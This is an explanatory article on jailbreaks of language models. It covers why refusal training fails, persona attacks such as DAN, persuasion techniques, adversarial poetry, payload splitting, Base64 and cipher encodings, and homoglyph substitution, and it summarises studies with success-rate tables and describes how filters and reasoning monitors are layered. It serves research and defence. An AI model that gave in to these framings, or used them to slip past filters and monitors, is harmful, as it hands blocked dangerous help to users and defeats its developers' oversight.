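# Jailbreaks of language models: techniques, success rates, defences and legal status

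## What a jailbreak is and why refusal training can fail

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The term comes from the older practice of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They learn from an enormous range of human writing, some of which could be dangerous if misused, so their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began sharing ways around its refusals on social media.

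*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a testable definition of a jailbreak. It starts from a prompt P that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P, whether or not that answer is correct.

Definitions from 2026 tend to be wider. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including filters and monitors as well as the model's own training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also defines jailbreaks as bypassing safeguards. The difference matters when comparing results across years. A prompt that got the model to comply would have counted as a success in the Berkeley tests, but on a well-defended system in 2026 a filter can block the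 model's answer before it reaches the user.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot, one that runs on its developer's servers, to write malware. The model receives a system prompt before the user's request. This contains standing instructions from the developer, or from the company that built the product, and the model treats them as more trustworthy than what the user types. A system prompt might tell the chatbot to answer only questions about train tickets, but it is only text that the model reads and does not block anything by itself.

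An input classifier may block the request before the model answers. Safety classifiers are detectors separate from the model. Anthropic describes the ones around its Claude Fable 5 model as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. If the request reaches the model, the model will most likely refuse, because the developer rewarded it during refusal training for declining requests of this kind. If the model starts writing malware anyway, an output classifier can check the answer and cut it off.

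Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and the developer can monitor this too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's post, that the visible answer has to follow the user's wishes about style and format but the hidden reasoning does not, so a model that has agreed to encode its answer may still show in its reasoning what it is about to do. They also recommend detectors that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. After the conversation the developer can still examine the account and close it, though by then the user may already have what they wanted.

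Stacking these layers means that an attacker who once had to fool one machine-learning system now has to fool several, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But safeguards can also affect ordinary users. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests (false positives).

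How a model behaves on plain requests is a poor guide to how it will behave under a jailbreak attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that every one was less safe under jailbreak attack than its ordinary safety rating indicated.

### Prompt injection and altered weights

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines jailbreaks in terms of deliberate efforts by users. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a job applicant might hide white text on the white page of a CV, asking the recruiter's model for a high rating. The recruiter, who is the user, never sees the text. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. An injected passage can contain a jailbreak,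 but prompt injection has a different victim, and many of the remedies are different too.

People can also remove a model's refusals by changing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can train it a little further, which is known as fine-tuning, until it stops refusing. After that, they don't need a clever prompt. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey since revised to cover work through 2026, cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety. The problem also extends beyond open-weight models. A July 2025 entry on FAR.AI's research page *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* reports that fine-tuning made models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with requests they would otherwise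 refuse.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations for why a model that refuses a plain request sometimes grants a disguised one, and most later work still starts from them.

The first is that developers train a model towards several goals at once, and the goals can conflict. The model learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to refuse some of them. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model on whose method GPT-4 builds, shows how this looks in the mathematics. Its training maximises a sum that in simplified form reads:

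reward for replies that people prefer − β × drift from an earlier version of the model + γ × skill at predicting ordinary text

The constants β and γ set how much each term counts. The model earns reward for refusing well but also for being helpful, and the other two terms pull it back towards what it was before it learned to refuse. The sum doesn't make refusal an absolute rule. An attacker can therefore write a prompt for which refusing scores badly on helpfulness and on the other two terms.

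Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. When a reader asks who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses. Another reader asks for a two-sentence summary of every chapter. The chatbot has also learned to follow such instructions exactly. After thirty summaries, that training strongly favours a thirty-first, so the chatbot writes it and reveals the murderer's name.

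Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the strongest models of spring 2023, with 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. One attack asked the model to begin its reply with a phrase of eager agreement. That instruction looks harmless, and training had penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model had written the phrase, it was unlikely to refuse, because people seldom agree to something in writing and then refuse it in the next sentence. The attack worked on GPT-4 for 22% of the requests, but for only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting. A second attack set style rules that excluded the words models usually use to refuse. It worked for 25% of the requests, and for none when the researchers reversed the rules.

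These comparisons are the best evidence because they change the ingredient that is supposed to matter and little else in the prompt. But they are small, and with 32 requests, success rates of 22% and 6% mean seven successes and two. The agreeable opening did not work at all on Claude v1.3.

### Mismatched generalisation

The second explanation is that refusal training uses a far smaller and more uniform set of examples than the vast and varied text from which a model gains its general abilities. The model can therefore interpret many forms of text in which it was never trained to refuse.

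The trainers of the publisher's chatbot wrote several thousand questions about the ending, all in plain English. Suppose a reader asks about the ending in Pig Latin. The chatbot learned to read Pig Latin in its general training, but its refusal training included nothing like this, so it answers as it would any other question.

The experiment behind this explanation used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. When both request and reply were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the 32 requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% because it could not follow the encoding, and 91% of its replies were too incoherent to classify. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and could make it worse, since refusal training would have to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards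 as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot read Base64 will not detect a dangerous answer written in it.

Claude v1.3's developer had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the test failed. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded, so the training's protection did not extend to other kinds of attack.

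Both models are long out of date, and their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get chemical-weapons help at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The claim about scale has held up better. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attacks on leading models, Xander Davies reported an R² of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which means that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. He credits the improvement he has seen to engineering work on safeguards.

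### How far the explanation goes

Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, and said their confirmation of the two causes was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for the failures are insufficiently understood. Researchers continue to use the hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the observation that refusal training tends to fit models to the attack patterns used in training. It tests whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined, and presents its results as support for mismatched generalisation.

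A rival classification, in Zhou, Sun and Meng's *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sorts 43 published attack methods by the weakness each one exploits. Some weaknesses come from training, much as in the Berkeley account, while others come from the way a model generates text. A model spreads limited attention over its whole input, so a harmful request buried in a lot of other material may get little of it. A model also writes each token based on the tokens before it, without going back to reconsider, so an opening that leans towards compliance tends to lead to a compliant answer.

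Both accounts can explain the agreeable opening from the 2023 experiment. Wei and colleagues argue that it makes the goals of training conflict, while Zhou and colleagues argue that this type of attack exploits the model's failure to look back at what it has written. If the training objective is at fault, developers need to train models differently, perhaps from the very start, as Wei and colleagues suggest. If generation is at fault, developers could leave the training alone and add checks while the model writes. Output classifiers and activation monitors are attempts at the second approach, and developers can use them without first settling which account is right.

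Classifiers do not eliminate the problem either. CNAS points out that every safeguard built by machine learning estimates the boundary between permitted and forbidden from examples, and no such estimate is perfect. This applies to classifiers as well as to the models they protect. Some successful input therefore probably always exists, but finding it may take more effort than it is worth.

### Scope, search and access

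A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few, while a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Definitions of "universal" vary. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain, whereas CNAS means one piece of added text that works across many requests, even in unrelated fields, as the early "Do Anything Now" persona for ChatGPT did. According to Davies, the distinction matters because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, and a universal jailbreak keeps working throughout. In practice scope is a matter of degree. The draft rating scale of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs from zero for a jailbreak tied to one specific action to three for one that reaches unrelated categories of cyberattack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks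 across capability gains*.

Attacks also differ in whether they use feedback from the target. A static attack is fixed in advance, while in a dynamic attack the attacker revises the prompt in light of the target's responses, often many times. Timm and colleagues use this feedback loop to distinguish the two. An attack is therefore still static if a second language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing how the target responds, or if the later messages in a conversation were all written beforehand. Dynamic attacks do better against the strongest defences, but the repeated queries make them expensive.

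An attacker's level of access determines what they can learn from each attempt. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to comply. Grey-box access gives partial information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. With black-box access, which is usual for attacks on hosted models, the attacker sees only the replies. Limiting attackers to replies offers less protection than it once did. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a method that CNAS describes as the strongest to date at refining an attack from replies alone. Peng and colleagues also note that strings calculated using white-box access to some models have worked on others, including closed ones.

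### The anatomy of an attack

Most jailbreaks combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues broke down attacks from published papers, code repositories and online forums, added a few of their own, and ended up with 67 techniques of four types.

| Type of block | Number | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document |
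| Augmentation | 21 | Adds pressure or context, such as a persona, a claim of authority or invented examples of earlier compliance |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content, by encoding it or turning text into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed further message after the model's first reply |

Only a core strategy can be used on its own; the other blocks are added to it. They can enter through the system prompt, the user's message, the record of earlier turns, or the results that software tools return to the model. An attacker who uses a model's API can often make up the earlier turns, including the model's replies.

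Attackers can combine techniques, so the number of possible attacks multiplies. Twenty-one augmentations, each either present or absent, allow 2²¹ settings, or about 2.1 million. Combining these with 23 core strategies gives about 48 million attacks. Including the choices of transformation and follow-up, and excluding combinations that don't make sense, there are more than 100 million variants. FAR.AI's testers could run only a sample of 1,500, but they still found universal jailbreaks in two of the four newest flagship models they tested in July 2026. They found none in the other two.

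Role play and encoding exploit different weaknesses, and one attack can use both. A persona or a claim of authority mostly gives the model a reason to comply, so it exploits competing objectives. An encoding mostly puts the request in a form that refusal training covers poorly, and it may also get past a simple filter. The strongest single attack in the 2023 Berkeley tests combined both kinds of device and succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, far more than any of its components did alone.

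Disguising a prompt helps an attack only if the model can still understand it. Timm and colleagues therefore allowed only one transformation per attack, because a prompt that has gone through several tends to become unreadable to the model.

They also rebuilt most of the public techniques instead of copying them word for word, because they expected developers to have already blocked the exact wording of anything widely shared. A developer who blocks a famous prompt has blocked one variant out of more than 100 million, and its components can still be used in others.

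## Role-play personas and other ways of reframing a request

The best-known jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, is a persona attack, which asks the model to speak as a character not bound by the model's rules. It appeared on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. An electrical engineering student who posts as walkerspider told Business Insider that he wrote his version in about an hour, after seeing other users make "evil" versions of the chatbot. He wanted a neutral version that ignored the restrictions, some of which he thought were blocking harmless material. The internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme credits a different user with the first guide to DAN, posted on 15 December, so it isn't clear who started it.

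Later versions still told ChatGPT to act as a second chatbot to which OpenAI's rules did not apply, and they repeated the point at length. According to Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT*, the fifth version added a points system in which the character started with 35, lost four whenever it refused, and "died" at zero. The user who wrote this version thought the threat made the character more obedient, but warned that ChatGPT went back to refusing when a request was too obvious.

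Sharing these prompts soon became a hobby. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could post jailbreaks, try other people's, and vote on how well they worked. Its founder compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game.

### Jailbreak prompts in the wild

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the prompts people were sharing. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 (about 9%) as jailbreaks, mostly from tags users had attached. Three people checked the tags by labelling a random sample of 400 prompts by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly.

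Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 prompts over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to pass their prompts on, to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

The study groups the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similarly worded prompts, which it calls "communities". Only 11 clusters contained nine or more prompts. The cluster of DAN and its close variants was the earliest and spread the most widely. Prompts in another included a claim that the user had switched on a special developer mode. Others set the conversation in a fictional world or called for two characters, the second of whom always contradicted the first.

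Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 questions from areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They tested every combination five times on each of six models. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered.

| Model | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
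| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The prompts had a larger effect on the more serious requests than the averages show, because many of the questions asked for things like legal advice or lobbying material, which the models usually provided anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the plain questions about illegal activity, 52% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one. The jailbreaks lowered its rate on political lobbying from 97% to 90%. A model playing one persona, written for a different purpose, declined to write campaign emails because that wasn't the character's role.

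Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, but Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a jailbreak prompt's length and its success.

The earliest of the five strongest prompts had been online for more than 240 days, but a prompt can stay online long after it stops working. Testing the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-3.5 gives a better measure of how long they worked. Their average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The November version also refused to add one and one when the question was placed inside one of the blocked prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the prompts regardless of the question they contained.

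### Why a persona changes the answer

Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a request to play a character is an ordinary instruction. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot, which must not reveal the murderer's name, to play the inspector from the novel, now retired and fond of discussing his old cases. The reader then asks the inspector about his most famous arrest. The chatbot would have to break character to protect the ending, so this is another case of competing objectives. The longer the role play has gone on, the more earlier text a refusal would contradict.

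In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023, since revised to cover models up to 2025), Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues suggest that a model can produce many characters from its training text, and that refusal training mainly shapes one of them, the helpful and honest assistant. Text about a killer rarely shows him being harmless, so a model playing a killer is less likely to write as the assistant would. On this view, a persona also exploits mismatched generalisation, because the attacker asks for a character that the training didn't cover.

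This is a hypothesis, and they did not look inside the models to test it. They also observed that the models tended to drop the role when a request was openly harmful, which fits the competition account better. Refusal training must still have had some influence on the character, or nothing would have made the models return to the assistant persona.

Collu and colleagues tested personas with 40 illicit questions about physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud. For each category they created a character, such as a mercenary or a scammer, with a detailed life story that the model helped to write. They then asked the questions in a new conversation in which the model played the character. For comparison, they also asked the questions with no character and with characters who had only a name. The table shows how many questions drew dangerous information, with or without a warning.

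| Character | GPT-3.5 Turbo (of 40) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary name (James Smith) | 5 | 14 |
| Villain's name invented by the model (Marcus Blackwood) | 27 | 27 |
| Propagandist's name with the title "Dr" | 4 | 28 |
| Full biography | 38 | 40 |

A sinister-sounding name was enough to get answers to 27 of the 40 questions from either model, which is good evidence that the character matters and not just the instruction to play one. But villainy can't be the whole explanation, since the doctor's name did as well as the villain's on Gemini, perhaps because the title made her sound trustworthy. Real villains such as Hitler did not work at all, because the models easily detected the user's intent. The comparison with the biographies is also not quite fair, because each biography was tested only on the ten questions that suited its character, while each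 name was tested on all 40.

The researchers later automated the attack, with a second copy of the model writing the prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each of the 40 questions with dangerous information in at least one of 20 runs. GPT-4o mini answered 39. The evidence on larger or newer rivals is thin, because the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on only two of the questions. Each model answered both. In five runs, DeepSeek V3 displayed a reply that a user could have read before a refusal replaced it. The researchers attribute the replacement to a separate filter.

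### Personas that a program evolved

A persona doesn't have to be a villain or relate to the request. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with descriptions of characters from novels and films and removed the names and background. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, then used a language model to blend and rewrite the descriptions over many rounds, each time keeping the ones that drew the fewest refusals.

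The evolved personas cut refusals by 50 to 70 percentage points on several models. One persona evolved on GPT-4o mini reduced refusals on the larger GPT-4o from 91% to 19%, in a test on prompts that were already jailbreak attempts. It worked less well on Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, where refusals fell only from 93% to 75%.

On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, a persona evolved on GPT-4o reduced that model's refusals from 99.2% to 0.8%, but the share of replies with harmful content rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. Instead of refusing, the model mostly avoided answering the request. This is roughly what one should expect, because the program had selected personas for avoiding refusals, not for getting useful answers. A study that counts any reply without a refusal as a successful jailbreak would have reported that GPT-4o's safeguards failed almost completely.

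The personas were more useful when added to other attacks, typically raising their success rates by 10 to 20 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues added one to a set of persuasive rewrites of the 520 requests, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 55% to 71%. They suggest that the persona weakens the tendency to refuse and the other technique then obtains the content. However, one combination did slightly worse on GPT-4o than the original attack alone. In these tests, the persona was in the system prompt, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't write.

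### Fiction, authority and persuasion

Other reframings change the apparent purpose of the request without giving the model a persona. The most similar to a persona is fiction, where the user asks for the harmful content as part of a story. This makes it unclear whether the rules for real requests apply. Crime is a legitimate subject for fiction, and a thriller in which someone picks a lock harms nobody. A story becomes a problem when a character explains a method that would also work in real life.

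A user can also claim a profession that would make the request legitimate. In one test, someone posing as a forensic scientist asked GPT-4 for an example of a social media post encouraging drunk driving, purely for research. GPT-4 wrote one, though it had refused the plain request. The model can't check credentials, and real forensic scientists do make unusual requests. Attackers have used the same approach in more serious cases, including by posing as security testers. In 2026, someone likewise presented a request to Claude Fable 5 as legitimate code-repair work.

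*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak techniques, counts appeals to real or invented authority as a form of persuasion. It gives the usual explanation for why persuasion works on language models, which is that they learned patterns of social influence from vast amounts of human dialogue.

The forensic scientist comes from the main study of the subject, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024). *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs* also supplied the persuasive rewrites in the persona experiment. Zeng and colleagues listed 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other social sciences, ranging from logical argument and expert endorsement to flattery, false promises and threats. They then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any harmful request using a given technique.

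The researchers first tested all 40 techniques on GPT-3.5, using 42 harmful questions that the model refused when they were asked plainly. They rewrote each question 20 times with each technique, for 33,600 prompts in all. Logical appeals and endorsements from an authority were among the most effective techniques, and succeeded more than 60% of the time in some categories of harm. Threats did comparatively badly, which gives little support to the theory behind DAN's points system.

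No technique worked best for every type of request. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where appeals to negative emotion did better. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by blocking a few kinds of argument, and doing so would also block things that honest users say. Looking for strange-looking text, as some early defences did, doesn't help either, because a persuasive request is normal, readable prose.

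In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues used 50 harmful requests and kept switching techniques until one worked. They succeeded on at least 92% of the requests to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This took up to ten passes through all 40 techniques, or as many as 400 attempts per request. With three passes, the success rates were 68% on Llama 2, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4. However, their definition of success was strict, counting only replies to which a GPT-4 judge gave the top score for harmfulness.

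The same three passes produced no successful jailbreaks of Claude 1 or Claude 2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training method, which used feedback from an AI system, may explain the difference, but they did not test this. Their results still show that a model can understand an argument without giving in to it.

Persuasive arguments worked slightly better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 in the early passes, possibly because GPT-4 was better at interpreting them. The 2023 Base64 attack also worked better on the more capable model.

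Some prompts imitate the developer's rules. Prompts in one of the clusters that Shen and colleagues found told the model to discard its existing guidelines and follow a replacement set. Those in another declared the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules. A prompt formatted as a policy document goes further, because both its format and its content suggest that it comes from someone entitled to set the rules. Such prompts exploit the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible.

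### Verse

Changing the style of a harmful request can be enough to jailbreak a model, even without a persona or a pretext. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English and Italian. Each was a short scene, full of imagery, that ended in an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, with no follow-up messages. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe.

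Results varied widely around the average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 45% of them, GPT-5 to 10%, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 nano to none.

Twenty poems by skilled authors might not say much about verse in general, so the researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark into poetry. The machine-made verse drew unsafe replies 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same prompts in prose. This is the stronger evidence, because it compares each request with its own original and covers many more of them. It also shows how much depends on the vendor:

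| Company | Prose | Machine-made verse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |

The paper calls rewriting requests as poems a universal jailbreak. That is a fair description for several vendors, but not for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models resisted more than 90% of the machine-made poems in 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer when requests were in verse than when they were in prose.

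Mismatched generalisation is the obvious explanation, since refusal training presumably contains very little verse. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up that describes the Italian study as a preprint awaiting peer review, gives this explanation. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model was the safest and the largest the least safe, as one would expect if a model has to understand a metaphor before it can act on it. But Bisconti and colleagues did not separate metre from metaphor or storytelling, so the imagery may account for most of the effect and the verse for very little.

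The exact percentages also warrant caution. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and all three were among the 25 models under test. People checked a sample of 600 replies and mostly agreed with the models' judgments. The judges could mark a reply as unsafe merely for going along with a harmful request, a much looser standard than the top harmfulness score that Zeng and colleagues required. Comparing the 62% success rate in one study with the 88% in the other therefore doesn't show whether poetry or persuasion works better.

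### Are personas obsolete?

The famous role-play prompts have largely stopped working. The DAN cluster stopped spreading after October 2023, and the November version of GPT-3.5 blocked most of the prompts that had worked in the spring. Collu and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier persona attack from the research literature because the model kept flagging the prompts as violations. Some developers had dealt with role-play attacks even sooner, since every such attack tried on Claude v1.3 failed.

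A safeguard that blocks a prompt can miss the same prompt in different words. Shen and colleagues tested this on the November version of GPT-3.5 by paraphrasing blocked prompts, translating them into Chinese and back, or adding typing errors. The best success rate had fallen to 48%, but altering a tenth of the words brought it back up to 86%. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's earlier score. Three prompts from the smaller clusters had never stopped working and still succeeded more than 80% of the time, apparently because they hadn't been copied widely enough for OpenAI to notice them.

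The invented biographies are better evidence that the mechanism survived, since they worked on models released two years after DAN and contained no instruction for the model to ignore its rules. But the newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and the poetry study deliberately left out the extra filters a company may place around a model. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests used personas only together with other techniques, so the universal jailbreaks they found don't show how much a persona contributes by itself.

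A developer could try to remove the problem by training models not to play characters. Collu and colleagues point out that such models would be less flexible and less creative, and that people also use role play to get more accurate and better-written answers.

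## Token smuggling, encodings and other languages

Token smuggling changes the form of a request so that safeguards miss something the model can still understand. The name refers to tokens, the pieces in which models read text. A program called a tokeniser cuts each prompt into tokens before it reaches the model. *Broken-Token* (2025), a paper on detecting disguised prompts, describes byte-pair encoding, one of the most common ways to build a tokeniser. This method repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words and random strings stay split into many short pieces.

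A word like "breaking" can be one token or two, "break" and "ing". *SafeDecoding* (2024) describes a defence called retokenisation that deliberately creates such splits by randomly skipping a fifth of the merges. The defence is practical only because models handle broken-up text well, and token smuggling relies on the same ability.

The term "token smuggling" dates from early 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a study of a prompt-hacking competition, credits it to a Reddit post and treats it as another name for payload splitting, in which the user divides a request into parts and the model joins them. In March 2023, four days after GPT-4's release, Pirate Wires' *gpt4 token smuggling* used the term for a jailbreak in which GPT-4 joined the parts only after it had started its reply. By August 2024 the meaning had widened to include synonyms, misspellings and Base64 in Schulhoff's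 *Obfuscation/Token Smuggling*, a page from an online guide to prompting, which called it "roughly the same as obfuscation".

### Two gaps

Disguising a request can get it past a model's refusal training, which may not have covered requests in that form (mismatched generalisation). It can also get the request past a filter. Filters must use little enough compute to run on every message, so they are often simpler than the models they protect and may fail to decode a question that the model can.

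Suppose the publisher, whose chatbot must not reveal who committed the murder, adds a filter that blocks any message containing the word "murderer". A reader who misspells the word gets past the filter, but the chatbot can still easily interpret the question and will probably refuse to answer. A reader who writes in a rare language may get past both, because the filter blocks only the English word and the chatbot was never trained to refuse in that language.

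Timm and colleagues give the same two reasons for including transformations in their 2026 tests.

### Splitting

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, borrowed a technique from malware writers, who sometimes split a malicious program into pieces that security software does not recognise. The researchers noticed that instruction-following models can do some of what a computer program does, such as storing text under a name and joining it to other text, so a user can send a request in parts.

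They wrote 25 scenarios covering hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake enthusiasm for products, and tested them against OpenAI's defences. The defences let through 13 of the plain requests, including every scam, and stopped the other 12. Splitting got 11 of those 12 through, and misspelling the sensitive words or replacing them with synonyms got all 12 through. No prompt took more than nine attempts to write.

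Simple misspellings worked, which suggests that the filters were the weak point. Models have little trouble understanding a misspelt word, and ChatGPT sometimes corrected the spelling in its reply. OpenAI then blocked many of the exact prompts, but Kang and colleagues found that modified versions still worked.

Splitting sensitive phrases into pieces can also defeat refusal training. Wei and colleagues automated the splitting by having GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases in their 32 requests. The attack worked on 34% of the requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude v1.3, the highest rate of any single technique they tested on Claude v1.3.

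Kang and colleagues argue that input filters can never fully prevent these attacks. In general, nobody can predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it, and they suggest the same applies to a prompt that a model has to assemble from pieces. But this argument is about the worst case, and a filter that is itself a capable language model can join two halves of a word as easily as its target can.

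An attacker can also send the parts in separate messages. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) classifies jailbreaks spread over a conversation as a kind of payload splitting.

### Encodings and ciphers

In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the Base64 attack succeeded 34% of the time when both the request and the reply were encoded, 9% when only the request was, and 6% when only the reply was. They infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has written so far, and that it is less likely to start refusing partway through a reply when that reply is encoded.

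Other disguises worked less often. A useful disguise has to be unlike the text used in refusal training, but the model must still be able to understand it. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers and symbols, worked on 9% of the requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3, probably because it is close enough to ordinary English for refusal training to carry over. ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, worked on 16% of the requests to GPT-4 and 3% of those to Claude v1.3. Most of the replies were unclear because the models could not follow the cipher.

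Yuan, Jiao and colleagues tested this trade-off more thoroughly in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023). They told each model that it was an expert in a cipher, explained the cipher, and included three examples of unsafe exchanges written in it. The table shows their English results for requests about crime. A reply is usable if it reads naturally and addresses the question.

| Form of the conversation | Usable replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Usable replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 |
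|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0% | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | not reported | 55% |
| Caesar cipher (shifted alphabet) | 0% | 94% | not reported | 73% |
| ASCII (numerical character codes) | 48% | 100% | 37% | 68% |
| Invented "Cipher Code", in plain English | 100% | 96% | 38% | 71% |
| Plain English with unsafe examples only | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

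Across all 11 subject areas, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies 24% of the time with ASCII, and GPT-4 did so 72% of the time. The last row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the unsafe examples alone caused these replies.

But the row above it doesn't fit the theory well. In that version, the prompt told the model to communicate in a "Cipher Code" that did not exist, and the whole conversation was in plain English. It worked about as well as the real ciphers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it evokes a secret cipher inside the model. A simpler explanation is that the expert role and the examples together act like a persona attack, in which case the role may also explain some of the real ciphers' success.

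Developers can quickly block attacks that use a particular encoding. When another team tried Base64 on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it worked on one of 520 requests. Whatever stopped those plain Base64 requests did not stop the conversations in other ciphers that Yuan and colleagues held with the same version.

### Look-alike letters

Some Cyrillic letters look identical to Latin ones but have different character codes. Swapping them into a word hides it from a filter that searches for the Latin spelling, even though the word looks the same to a person. The tokeniser also splits the altered word into unfamiliar pieces, so the model must infer its meaning from context. *Guarding the Guardrails* groups these look-alikes with emojis, Base64 and rare languages.

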